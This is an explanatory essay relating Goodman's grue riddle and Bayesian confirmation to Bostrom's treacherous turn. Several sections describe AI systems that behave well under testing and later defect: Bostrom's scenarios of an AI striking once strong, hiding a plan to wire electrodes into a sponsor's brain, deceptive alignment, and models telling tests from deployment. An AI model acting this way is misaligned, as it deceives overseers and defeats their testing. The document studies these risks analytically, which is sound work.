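# Goodman's new riddle of induction and the treacherous turn

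## Goodman's riddle and the treacherous turn

The new riddle of induction is a problem about evidence. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman published an early version in 1946 and the best-known one in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). In the standard example, every emerald that anyone has examined has been green, which seems a good reason to expect the next one to be green too. Goodman showed that the same emeralds fit equally well with a rule under which every emerald not yet examined is blue.

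The treacherous turn is a much later idea, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In this scenario, an AI system cooperates with people while it is weak and turns on them once it is strong enough to succeed. During the cooperative period, researchers collect the same long record of good behaviour that they would have collected from a system that was going to stay good.

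### Which regularities support predictions

Goodman's problem builds on an older one, which David Hume raised in 1739. Hume asked what reasoning leads people from observed cases to unobserved ones, for instance from bread that has nourished them to the next loaf. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. The inference seems to need a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish that principle, because supposing that the course of nature changes involves no contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience already assumes it. Hume concluded that the inference rests on custom, as when people who have felt heat from many flames expect it from the next one.

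In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman (1954) thought this answer was better than its reputation. People justify a deduction by showing that it follows accepted rules, and they justify the rules by showing that they fit the deductions people accept. When a rule and a deduction conflict, people give up whichever they are less willing to keep. Goodman held that induction can be justified in the same way and needs no other justification. The remaining task is to state the rules of induction. The obvious first rule is that a generalisation gains support from its instances. For example, one piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does.

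The rule fails for some hypotheses. If one man in a lecture room is a third son, that gives no reason to think that the other men there are too, although "all men in this room are third sons" has the same logical form as the claim about copper. Hume's account is too loose because only some regularities create expectations. Partway through Goodman's lecture, every word so far had come before the final sentence, but nobody in the audience would have inferred that the final sentence would never arrive. Goodman therefore asked, "What hypotheses are confirmed by their positive instances?" Such hypotheses are called *projectible*, meaning that their observed instances support them for unobserved cases.

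### Grue

Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how serious the problem is. For a given time t, a thing is grue(t) if it is green and someone has examined it by t, or if it is blue and nobody has examined it by t. When the exact time does not matter, we can omit the t.

| Emerald | Is it green? | Is it grue(t)? |
|---|---|---|
| Green, examined by t | Yes | Yes |
| Blue, examined by t | No | No |
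| Green, not examined by t | Yes | No |
| Blue, not examined by t | No | Yes |

(Strictly speaking, emeralds are green by definition. Philosophers ignore this for the sake of the example.)

*Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks 2006) compares two arguments. The first has a thousand premises, "emerald 1 is green", "emerald 2 is green" and so on, and the conclusion that all emeralds are green. The second replaces "green" with "grue" throughout, so its conclusion is that all emeralds are grue. If instances support generalisations, both arguments are good. But a grue emerald that nobody has examined by t is blue, so the same observations support incompatible predictions about the next stone.

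The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* points out that anyone could define infinitely many predicates on this pattern, each with its own incompatible prediction. The predictions don't have to be about emeralds, either. Goodman let "emerose" apply to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. All emeroses examined so far are grue, which by the same rule supports the prediction that roses examined later will be blue, and a rule of induction that permits this doesn't rule out any prediction.

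Goodman accepted that the observed emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and not its rival. He wanted to explain why, and his answer relied on how words had been used in past predictions. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) distinguishes Hume's riddle, which is about people's inability to justify their expectations, from Goodman's, which is about their inability to explain which assumptions they are already making. Scorzato proposes a new solution, having found that none has won wide acceptance in the seventy years since Goodman's book.

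On Goodman's definition, no emerald changes colour, though readers often take grue emeralds to be stones that turn from green to blue at time t. A stone that someone examined last year and found green stays both green and grue for ever. If all emeralds are grue, the blue ones are already in the ground, and examiners have so far happened to find only green ones. *Reply to Israel on the New Riddle of Induction* (Kowalenko, 2011) quotes Israel's comparison to someone emptying a jar of marbles, who might draw out all the green ones before coming to the blue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore agree about the examined emeralds, including their colour after t, and differ only about emeralds that nobody has examined by t.

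Kowalenko shows that Goodman himself sometimes used the colour-changing version, though it is a misreading of his original riddle, and argues that both versions raise the same general problem of projecting from some cases to others. That seems right about the problem, but the two versions describe different worlds. Only the colour-changing version includes a sudden event at t, which invites the question of what caused it.

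### Prior, likelihood and posterior

We can describe support more exactly with probability. A hypothesis's *prior* is its probability before a piece of evidence arrives. Its *likelihood* is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Its *posterior* is its probability after the evidence arrives. By Bayes' theorem, each hypothesis's posterior is its prior multiplied by its likelihood, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to 1.

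A jar holds either only green marbles or green and blue marbles in equal numbers. Someone who considers the two hypotheses equally probable gives each a prior of 1/2. She draws a marble, puts it back, shakes the jar and draws again, and both draws are green. The likelihood of two green draws is 1 if the jar is all green and 1/4 if it is mixed. Multiplying by the priors gives 1/2 and 1/8, and rescaling these so that they sum to 1 gives posteriors of 4/5 and 1/5. Drawing a single blue marble would have reduced the probability of the all-green hypothesis to zero.

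When two hypotheses both survive the evidence, rescaling preserves the ratio of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that evidence true under both hypotheses cannot distinguish them, so a person who began twice as confident in one as in the other should stay twice as confident in it. The arithmetic alone does not favour expecting more of the same. In the entry's example, a researcher has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Whether she should now be more confident that the next raven will be black depends on her prior probabilities, and some consistent priors would make her less confident.

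### Training, testing and deployment

Current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers called weights. In *training*, an algorithm runs the model on examples and adjusts the weights to improve its performance, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Post-training then refines it, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not.

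*Testing* means running the model on chosen tasks to see how it behaves. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. *Deployment* means making the system available for its intended use, inside or outside the company. The boundary isn't sharp, because developers often keep adjusting a model after release in response to user reports.

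No set of tests covers everything that users will ask of a model. One result is that a model's performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk afterwards, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evaluation gap". The report also finds that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, which makes it possible for them to behave differently in each.

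### What Bostrom meant by a treacherous turn

Bostrom leads up to the definition with a story, which *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints from the 2014 book. Over some decades, automated cars crash less as their software improves, and military robots do less unintended damage. The public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then build a promising general system and test it in a sandbox, where it cannot affect the outside world. It behaves well, and even better as they raise its intelligence, but disaster follows when they release it.

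Bostrom defines the treacherous turn as a scenario in which an AI behaves cooperatively while weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and begins to reshape the world according to its own values. This thought experiment shows that an AI can get excellent test results and still turn later, but it doesn't establish how probable that is.

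Bostrom warned against limiting the definition of a treacherous turn to the obvious case, in which an AI behaves well so that it can survive and grow stronger. An AI might not care about its own survival if it expected its builders to give its successor a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined the failure would trust the next system more.

In another of Bostrom's cases, the AI's final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by pleasing the sponsor in roughly the intended way, so it answers questions helpfully and makes money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. If it is still too weak to act on this idea, it may start to hide it, but its earlier helpfulness was not a pretence. Later writers often leave this case out.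 For example, *Treacherous Turn*, plex's entry on a website for AI safety research, describes a system that "has been pretending to be aligned", that is, to have the aims its developers intended.

This kind of pretence is close to what researchers call *deceptive alignment*. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They studied the possibility that a trained model is itself an optimiser, searching for ways to achieve a goal that may differ from the objective used to score it in training. They suggest that such a model might come to represent the training objective and learn that training will change it if it scores poorly. It would then score well in order to protect its own goal. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and Wheaton argues for a probability below 1% in *Deceptive Alignment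 is <1% Likely by Default*.

Deceptive alignment is about why a model behaves well in training, while a treacherous turn is about what it does afterwards. Either can occur without the other. The AI with the happy sponsor turns without having deceived anyone in training, and a deceptively aligned model won't turn if it never gets a good opportunity.

A model can also go wrong in new conditions without any plan to do so. Suppose a network sorts parcels from photographs, and all its training photographs came from a warehouse with white lighting. It has learned to rely on the colour of the labels, so at a new site with yellow lamps it sends parcels to the wrong towns. The misrouting serves no goal of the network's, and the network was hiding nothing in the first warehouse, yet its record up to the move may have been spotless. This case too falls under the term *late-defecting model*, which means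 any model that behaves as intended throughout training and testing and departs from that behaviour under some later condition, for whatever reason.

### Two functions that agree on the data

The emeralds and the models share a simple mathematical description. Let D be a set of cases, and let f and g be two functions that assign an outcome to every case, where

f(x) = g(x) for every x in D, and f(x\*) ≠ g(x\*) for some x\* outside D.

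In the emerald case, D contains the stones examined up to time t. The function f assigns green to every emerald, while g assigns green to those in D and blue to the rest. For AI models, the cases are situations and the outcomes are what a model does in them. D contains every situation from training and testing, f is the behaviour of a model that continues to act as intended, and g is the behaviour of a late-defecting model. The date or circumstance at which f and g begin to differ is the *switching condition*. In Bostrom's scenario, it is the point at which the AI is strong enough to succeed.

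Goodman had already put the riddle this broadly, calling prediction from past to future a narrower version of "projecting from any set of cases to others". But the description is easy to satisfy: given any f, and any D that leaves out at least one case, someone can construct a g that agrees with f on D and differs from it on a case outside D. So the shared form does not yet show that a late-defecting model poses the same difficulty as grue, or that a good reason for preferring "green" would also be a reason to trust a well-behaved AI. It does show that a good reason for favouring one function would have to draw on something other than D, since both functions match everything in D and adding more cases on which they agree changes nothing.

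## Rival hypotheses that fit the same evidence

In symbols, Bayes' theorem for a hypothesis H and evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

The posterior is on the left, and the prior times the likelihood is on the right. The rescaling comes from P(E), the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses. It is the same whichever hypothesis we ask about, so it cancels when we divide the formula for one hypothesis by the formula for another:

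P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

The *odds* between two hypotheses are the ratio of their probabilities. Evidence multiplies these odds by the ratio of the likelihoods. *Tied* hypotheses give the evidence so far the same probability, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them stay at their initial value while the tie lasts.

### Two sets of priors for the emeralds

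Suppose a woman examines emeralds one at a time, and let t count emeralds instead of days. "Green" is the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. "Grue(t)" is the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue(t), meaning that the first t she examines are green and all later ones are blue.

In case (a), she considers only "green" and grue(1000), and gives each a prior of 1/2. She then examines 999 emeralds and finds them all green. Both hypotheses imply this, so both likelihoods are 1, P(E) is also 1, and each posterior is still 1/2. She was already certain of what she would see, so seeing it doesn't change her probabilities. The thousandth emerald won't help either, because both hypotheses imply that it is green. Only the 1,001st can distinguish them, and even after a thousand green emeralds she should consider it equally likely to be green or blue.

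Most people feel that a thousand green stones ought to count as evidence for "green". They do for someone who began with a wider range of rival hypotheses. In case (b), "green" again has a prior of 1/2, but the other half is spread over an infinite series of rivals, grue(1), grue(2), grue(3) and so on. Each grue(t) has a prior of 2^−(t+1), so grue(1) gets 1/4, grue(2) gets 1/8, and the prior keeps halving at each step.

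After n green emeralds, every rival that switches before the nth emerald is out, because it implied a blue stone that did not appear. The survivors are grue(n) and its successors, whose priors add up to 2^−n. "Green" still has its 1/2. Rescaling gives

P("green" | n green emeralds) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 2^−n) = 1 / (1 + 2^(1−n)).

For n = 10 this is 512/513, or about 0.998.

| Green emeralds so far | Rivals eliminated | Probability of "green" | Probability of grue(10) | Odds between them |
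|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.5 | 0.00049 | 1024 to 1 |
| 2 | grue(1) | 0.667 | 0.00065 | 1024 to 1 |
| 5 | grue(1) to grue(4) | 0.941 | 0.00092 | 1024 to 1 |
| 10 | grue(1) to grue(9) | 0.998 | 0.00097 | 1024 to 1 |
| 11 | grue(1) to grue(10) | 0.999 | 0 | none |

This is confirmation by elimination. The probability of "green" rises because the evidence has ruled out other hypotheses, and the probability of every surviving hypothesis rises in the same proportion. Over the first ten emeralds, the probabilities of "green" and grue(10) both almost double. The odds between them don't change until the eleventh emerald, for which they predict different colors.

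Nothing in this arithmetic favours "green" as such. If the woman had swapped the priors of "green" and grue(1000), the same ten emeralds would have raised grue(1000) to 0.998. The early eliminations help whichever survivor had the head start, and in case (b) that was "green" only because she put it there. (A preference for hypotheses with short descriptions is one way to arrive at priors like hers.)

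How fast confidence in "green" grows also depends on the priors. Infinitely many rivals share a finite amount of probability, so the share of the very late switchers must eventually become tiny. If "green" is true and starts above zero, its posterior therefore approaches 1, but this can take arbitrarily long. Someone who puts the whole rival half on grue(1,000,000) will still be evenly split between it and "green" after a million emeralds. When a long record makes people confident in "green", this is partly because the record has eliminated the early switchers and partly because people already thought late switchers improbable.

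### Where unequal priors could come from

Sober's *No Model, No Inference* (1994) uses Bayes' theorem to show that Goodman was wrong to think that green emeralds confirm "green" but not its grue rival. If confirming a hypothesis means raising its probability, then evidence confirms any hypothesis that implies it, unless the evidence was already certain. Ten green emeralds confirm grue(10) in case (b), as the table shows. Sober measures the amount of confirmation by subtracting the prior from the posterior. By that measure, "green" gains far more than grue(10), about 0.498 against 0.0005, entirely because their priors differ.

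A generalisation can also gain probability without its next instance becoming any more probable. Sober's example is an urn that someone has filled with a thousand balls from a source that is half red and half green. Suppose 250 balls come out and all are green. The hypothesis that the whole urn was green is now much more probable than before, because a quarter of what it implies has come true. Yet the next ball still has a probability of 1/2 of being green, since chance fixed the colour of each ball separately. (Sober has the balls go back after each draw, which spoils the example. The draws would then carry information about the mixture in the urn, and 250 greens would raise the probability of another to about 0.6. The point holds if the balls stay out.)

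So a prediction about the next emerald needs some link between the examined emeralds and the unexamined ones. Sober expresses this link as a covariance, P(E and N) − P(E) × P(N), where E is the evidence and N is the prediction that a particular unexamined emerald is green. The evidence raises the probability of N only if the covariance is positive. In case (a) it is zero for the 999 green emeralds and emerald 1001. In case (b) it is about 0.25 for the first ten emeralds and the eleventh. Even a positive covariance may not make green the more probable colour, because it might raise a small probability only slightly.

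Sober suggests that a positive covariance might arise because emeralds share a microstructure that determines their colour. This is a good reason to expect more green emeralds, but it already assumes something about unexamined emeralds. Sober doesn't think priors can replace such assumptions. A subjective prior only reports how confident someone feels, while an objective one should describe a chance process, and the laws of nature weren't selected by chance. He concludes that data support a conclusion only together with a model of how the two are related, so past experience and pure reasoning alone can't solve the problem.

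Other Bayesians are content with personal priors, but Avni (2024) notes that they must arguably accept that someone could rationally infer that emeralds are grue.

Branden Fitelson asked what the riddle shows about inductive logic. Rudolf Carnap had tried to define in logical terms how strongly one sentence supports another, and Goodman's example seemed to refute this. Restall's *In Banff* (2007), a report on one of Fitelson's talks, presents the reply as an analogy with classical logic, in which, oddly, a contradiction implies every sentence. Some logicians reject classical logic partly for that reason, since someone who discovers a contradiction in her beliefs shouldn't start believing everything. The standard defence is that logic covers what follows from what, and that we need a further principle to get from there to what someone should believe.

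Fitelson argued that Goodman's case against Carnap also needs the requirement of total evidence, a principle that connects logical support to what people should believe. Under this principle, evidence supports a hypothesis for a person if and only if it logically supports the hypothesis relative to everything she knows. Bayesians already have a reason to doubt this, known as the problem of old evidence. If she knows that the emeralds were green, that fact has a probability of 1 relative to everything she knows, so it cannot raise the probability of anything. Restall agreed with Fitelson's argument but added that anyone who gives up the principle should offer another, because logical support must have some bearing on what people should believe.

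This may answer Goodman's challenge to inductive logic, but it doesn't change the odds between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Fitelson was aware that a low prior for grue might look unjustified. In *Random Emeralds*, Neth quotes the worry that such a prior is only "some sort of 'a priori' prejudice against 'grue' hypotheses", and looks for a better reason for it in the way people collect emeralds.

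Neth assumes that the stones come up at random, regardless of their colour. Suppose we knew that five of the next ten emeralds would be green. The colours could come up in any of 252 orders, and we would have no reason to think one order more probable than another. Grue(5) requires the order in which the five greens come first, so its prior cannot be higher than 1 in 252. With fifty emeralds, five of them green, the limit falls to 1 in 2,118,760. "Green" has no such limit, because stones that are all green have only one order of colours.

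Both worked cases break this rule. If there are two thousand emeralds, Neth's assumptions limit the probability of grue(1000) to less than one in 10^600, but case (a) gave it 1/2. A person with those priors must think that something connects a stone's colour with its place in the sequence.

A defender of grue could make the same argument using "grue" and "bleen", where a stone is bleen if it is blue and examined by t, or green and not examined by t. The defender could treat all orders of grue and bleen stones as equally probable, and conclude that "green" is the improbable one. Neth replies with the case of two emeralds and t = 1. If grue is followed by bleen, both stones are green, and if bleen is followed by grue, both are blue. Giving the two orders equal probability therefore means thinking that two greens are exactly as probable as two blues, which random sampling gives no reason to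 believe.

The defender can insist that grueness, and not colour, is independent of the order of examination. Neth grants that this is consistent, but it is a strange belief about the world, and speaking a language that contains the word "grue" does not commit anyone to it. I find this persuasive for emeralds in a fair sample, but Neth's own example of a mine shows that it does not hold in every case. If green emeralds weigh less than blue ones and tend to lie nearer the surface, miners should expect to find the green ones earlier. Neth's assumptions are a model in Sober's sense, and where they are false, it may be reasonable to expect a switch from green to blue.

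### Two kinds of underdetermination

When evidence leaves a choice between hypotheses open, philosophers of science call this *underdetermination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We know that she did not buy six oranges, but not whether she bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. The entry then distinguishes two problems that writers often treat as one.

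*Holist* underdetermination arises when a prediction fails. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis implies an observation only when combined with other assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work. A failed prediction therefore shows only that at least one of the hypothesis and these assumptions is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also turned out to be slightly off, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

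Duhem concluded that no single experiment can decisively refute one theory and establish its rival. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault's experiment favoured the wave theory. But the particle theory's prediction also depended on many other assumptions, and Duhem thought physicists could have kept the theory by changing some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* adds that the experiment produced only a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one. Interpreting this as a result about speed took a good deal of theory.

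*Contrastive* underdetermination occurs when the same body of evidence supports different theories equally well, and it does not require a failed prediction. A common example is that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph. Each new point eliminates infinitely many of them and leaves infinitely many others. Case (b) has the same structure, and grue is a contrastive problem because every prediction of both hypotheses has come true.

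Holism still matters here, because the eliminations in case (b) assumed the observations were accurate. A stone that looks blue refutes the "green" hypothesis only if the light was normal and the stone was an emerald. In practice, a surprising stone makes a hypothesis much less probable but does not reduce its probability to zero.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine took both problems much further than Duhem. In 1951 Quine described all of a person's beliefs, including mathematics and logic, as a single web that touches experience only at its edges. If I believe there are brick houses on Elm Street and then fail to see any, I can give up the belief, or decide I am on another street, or even that I am hallucinating. On this view, people can keep any belief if they change enough of the others. Quine also held that rival theories could fit every possible observation, writing in 1975, "Surely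 there are alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways." According to the encyclopedia's notes, Quine gave no separate argument for this.

The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in 1990 that Quine had shown only what people *can* do when a prediction fails. Someone who saves a favourite theory by blaming hallucination every time is not being reasonable, and the ordinary standards of scientific reasoning rule out most such moves. The encyclopedia's answer on Quine's behalf is that those standards are also part of the web of belief, so they can be revised. That seems a fair reading of Quine, but it comes close to general scepticism and gives no reason to doubt one scientific theory more than another.

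### Theories that no observation could separate

Some contrastive ties between rival hypotheses hold only for the evidence so far. In others, the rivals are *empirically equivalent*, meaning they agree about every possible observation.

Bas van Fraassen's 1980 example of empirical equivalence is Newton's physics. Newton believed that the universe as a whole was at absolute rest, but his laws imply exactly the same observations if the whole universe is moving at a constant velocity. Each possible velocity gives a different theory, and no measurement from inside the universe could distinguish them. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio between any two of these theories is 1 for every possible piece of evidence, so the odds between them can never change. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, notes that the priors alone fix these odds.

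Such examples motivate a general argument against scientific knowledge, which Tulodziecki sets out in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*. It has two premises: every theory has empirically equivalent rivals that contradict it, and only fit with the observations counts when we decide what to believe. If both are true, evidence can never justify believing any particular theory.

Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked both premises in 1991. Against the claim that every theory has such rivals, they argued that judgements of empirical equivalence are provisional, because nobody can draw up a final list of a theory's observable consequences. What counts as observable changes as people invent instruments. Tools for reading a network's internal workings, for example, might separate two models whose behaviour has been the same. Theories also need auxiliary assumptions before they imply any observation,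 and those change too. Newton's laws had made uniform motion indistinguishable from absolute rest, but many nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in an ether at rest, and on that assumption optical experiments should have revealed the difference. Michelson and Morley looked for such an effect in 1887 and did not find it, but the added assumption had made the difference testable for a time.

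Defenders of the general argument can accept this, because they need only claim that a theory has *some* empirically equivalent rival at any given time, and the rival can change over time. They can also apply the argument to whole systems of belief, including auxiliary assumptions.

Laudan and Leplin's other objection was that two theories can have the same observable consequences and still differ in how well the evidence supports them. Evidence can support a hypothesis that does not imply it. Magnetism in old rocks supports the theory of continental drift, and through it the hypothesis that regional climates have changed, although that hypothesis implies nothing about magnetism. A hypothesis can also imply a true observation without being supported by it. Their example is the hypothesis that regularly reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. It implies that a boy who regularly reads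 scripture will reach puberty, but he would have reached puberty anyway.

This is a good objection to the idea that all that matters is how well the evidence fits a theory's own consequences, but I doubt that it breaks a complete tie. If two theories give the same probability to all the evidence, from magnets to puberty, Bayes' theorem leaves their odds unchanged. Any remaining difference must lie in their priors, and a connection with a better-supported theory may well be a reason to give one of them a higher prior.

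Norton objects to the examples philosophers use. To prove in a few pages that two theories agree about all observations, a philosopher has to show that their theoretical structures are closely similar, but then they may be two formulations of one theory. Matrix mechanics and wave mechanics looked like different theories of the atom in the 1920s, and physicists came to regard them as two forms of quantum mechanics. In van Fraassen's example, the absolute velocity of the universe isn't needed to derive any observation, and physicists now generally drop it, which leaves a single theory.

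Norton does not claim to have proved that the velocities are unreal. Someone could insist that there is a fact about how fast the universe is drifting that nobody can discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there is also no guarantee that every theory has a version we can find with the surplus removed. Still, a few examples that may not be genuine are weak support for a claim about all theories.

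Some rivals fail in a different way. Suppose God created the earth in 4004 BC, complete with fossils. This hypothesis agrees with standard geology about every rock, but only because its author used standard geology to work out what the rocks should look like and then denied the history. As Norton observes, nothing in the fossils points to 4004 BC rather than 8008 BC or last Tuesday.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

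The philosopher Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, agrees that nobody has shown that all theories have empirically equivalent rivals. In his view, the methods for constructing such rivals produce either a version of Descartes's deceiving demon, which threatens all knowledge equally, or an addition that changes no predictions, such as absolute velocity. But he thinks scientists have a more ordinary reason to worry, because a rival can cast doubt on the accepted theory if the evidence available now supports both equally well. Even if later evidence favors one of them, the problem remains if there is usually another equally supported rival.

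Stanford's evidence is historical. As mechanics moved from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and on to current physics, the evidence that scientists took to support their own theory at each stage also strongly supported later theories that nobody had yet conceived. He argues that this has happened in virtually every field, so the evidence for current theories probably also strongly supports theories we have yet to conceive. Duhem had already noted that refuting the particle theory of light would establish the wave theory only if light had to be one or the other, and he asked why it could not be something else.

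Many philosophers are not convinced. Philip Kitcher responds to such worries by saying that critics should produce a rival, and then scientists can consider whether it is serious. Stanford argues that scientists have a poor record of thinking of serious rivals in time. He accepts that this record is fallible evidence, and the inference from it assumes that present-day science resembles past science in the relevant way.

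Unconceived hypotheses are a problem for the arithmetic in case (b) too. The figure of 0.998 is correct if emeralds are either all green or green up to some point and blue afterwards. It leaves no probability for emeralds that turn out red, or for possibilities that the woman who set the priors never thought of. Adding a new hypothesis to her list would lower the probabilities of the existing ones without changing the odds between them.

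### Where grue belongs

The evidence so far fits "green" and grue(1000) equally well, but they imply different colors for emerald 1001, which anyone can dig up and look at. Because the two hypotheses are not empirically equivalent, Norton's suspicion that empirically equivalent theories may be the same theory stated in two ways cannot apply to them. He himself treats grue as a separate problem. Read broadly, he says, it is a version of Hume's problem that any pattern can continue in many ways and past observations don't determine which.

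Every rival eventually stops being tied, but at each stage others still fit the evidence equally well. For example, finding that emerald 1001 is green refutes grue(1000) but not grue(2000). This resembles the recurring ties that worry Stanford, except that the grue rivals are easy to think of and usually nobody has an independent reason to take them seriously. Recurring ties also need not leave a constant amount of doubt. In case (b), infinitely many rivals survive at every stage, yet their combined probability halves with each new emerald, apart from a small correction for rescaling.

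A slight change to the definition produces a rival that no observation can ever distinguish from the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Under this rival, emeralds are green if anyone ever examines them and blue otherwise. Looking at another stone cannot test this, because that stone then counts as examined. In 1996 the philosopher André Kukla used the same device to build a rival to any theory, in which the world behaves as the theory describes when somebody is observing it and differently when nobody is.

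Van Fraassen advised believing only that a good theory is right about what can be observed, and taking no view on the rest. Someone who follows this advice need not take a view on the velocity of the universe. But "grue(1000)" and "green" disagree about a stone that can be observed, so the same caution does not avoid the choice between them. Critics point out that a theory can be right about every observation so far and wrong about the next. Van Fraassen accepts that risk as the least anyone can take while still using science.

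Saul Kripke's "quus" is constructed like grue but raises a different question, about what a person means by a word. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke defined x quus y as x + y when both numbers are below 57, and as 5 otherwise. If a man has never added a number as large as 57, all his past sums fit quus as well as plus. When he is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125, a sceptic tells him that he has changed his rule, because by "plus" he always meant quus and the answer should be 5.

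Goodman assumed that "green" and "grue" have definite meanings, and asked which of them the emeralds support. Kripke's sceptic asks whether anything about a person's past, including everything that went through their mind, makes it true that they meant one rule and not another. The sceptic denies that there was any fact about which rule they meant. Seeing more of the person's sums would not answer this, and neither would better priors, because a prior is a probability that some hypothesis is true.

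## Rejecting grue because of the kind of predicate it is

Many people's first reaction to grue is to object to the predicate itself, because its definition mentions a time, whereas "green" names a colour. If only predicates like "green" are projectible, nobody needs special priors to predict that future emeralds will be green.

Carnap defended a version of this reply in 1947. He called a property *purely qualitative* if we can express it without naming any particular thing, place or time, such as being blue or not warm. A *purely positional* property, such as being the stone at a certain spot, only picks out a position. An example of a *mixed* property is being red and somewhere other than that spot. Carnap tentatively suggested that purely qualitative properties are projectible, that purely positional ones are not, and that mixed ones needed more study. Grue is mixed, because its definition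 combines two colours with a time.

### Defining green from grue and bleen

Goodman answered by turning the definition round, with the help of "bleen", the partner of "grue". For anything that is either green or blue, the two vocabularies match up like this:

| | Examined by t | Not examined by t |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | grue | bleen |
| **Blue** | bleen | grue |

We can also start with "grue" and "bleen" and use them to define the colours. A thing is green if it is grue and someone has examined it by t, or if it is bleen and nobody has. A thing is blue if it is bleen and someone has examined it by t, or if it is grue and nobody has. These definitions are as accurate as the original ones, but now "green" and "blue" are defined by reference to a time.

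So whether the definition of a predicate mentions a time depends on which predicates we start from. Carnap required the basic predicates of his language to stand for simple properties, which cannot be analysed into simpler ones. This excludes grue as a basic predicate if green is simple and grue is not, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would say the opposite, and we cannot tell from the emeralds examined so far who is right.

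In 1968 the philosopher Richard Swinburne looked instead at how people tell whether a predicate applies. People can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but they can't tell that it is grue without knowing whether t has passed. Defining "green" in terms of "grue" doesn't change this. When the two predicates lead to conflicting predictions, Swinburne would project the one that people can apply without knowing the object's relation to a particular time or place.

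Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, object that Swinburne's rule blocks some good inferences. "Born in France" mentions a place, yet we can estimate from a random sample of a group what share of the group was born there. Swinburne meant his rule to apply only when predictions conflict, but every prediction about people born in France conflicts with a grue-like one that also mentions places or times, and the rule doesn't favor either.

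The rule also permits some bad inferences. Suppose a jeweller describes each of ten green emeralds so precisely, by weight, shape and flaws, that no other emerald fits any of the descriptions. She then defines a predicate that applies to anything that fits one of the descriptions or is blue. This predicate mentions no time or place, and all ten emeralds satisfy it because each fits its own description. Projecting it onto all other emeralds leads to the prediction that they are blue.

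Another problem is that some sensible predicates seem to depend on place or time. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, gives the example of "at home", which applied to three different places in turn while he was a graduate student. One could still safely predict that he would be at home at the end of each day. For centuries, followers of Aristotle believed that lifeless objects naturally move in straight lines below the moon and in circles above it. Newton and others had to discover that the same laws apply everywhere.

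### Goodman's answer: entrenchment

Goodman's own solution, in the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, has had surprisingly little attention, as Dorst (2014) remarks in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*. It relies on how well *entrenched* a predicate is. People *project* a hypothesis when they adopt it after checking some but not all of its cases. The more often they have projected hypotheses containing a predicate, the better entrenched that predicate is.

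To be a candidate for projection, a hypothesis must have some positive instances, no known counterexamples and some unchecked cases. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both qualify, but they conflict about the unchecked emeralds. Goodman favors the green hypothesis because people have projected "green" far more often than "grue", which makes "green" better entrenched. He also compares the hypotheses' subjects, which is how he deals with "emerose". If two conflicting hypotheses are about equally well entrenched, neither is projectible until further evidence refutes one of them.

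A word's record belongs to the class of things it applies to, not to its sound, so the French "vert" shares the record of "green". The rule still seems to count against new scientific terms, which have no record. Goodman dealt with this partly by letting a new term inherit entrenchment from a broader one, so the name of a newly discovered metal can inherit some from the long record of "metal".

He also used *overhypotheses*, which are generalisations about whole classes of the things that a narrower hypothesis describes. In his example, someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that each contained marbles of only one colour, though the colour differed from bag to bag. She then draws one red marble from a new bag. One marble would normally be weak evidence that the whole bag is red, but here it is much stronger, because the earlier bags support the overhypothesis that every bag in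 the stack is uniform in colour. They support it even if none of them contained red marbles.

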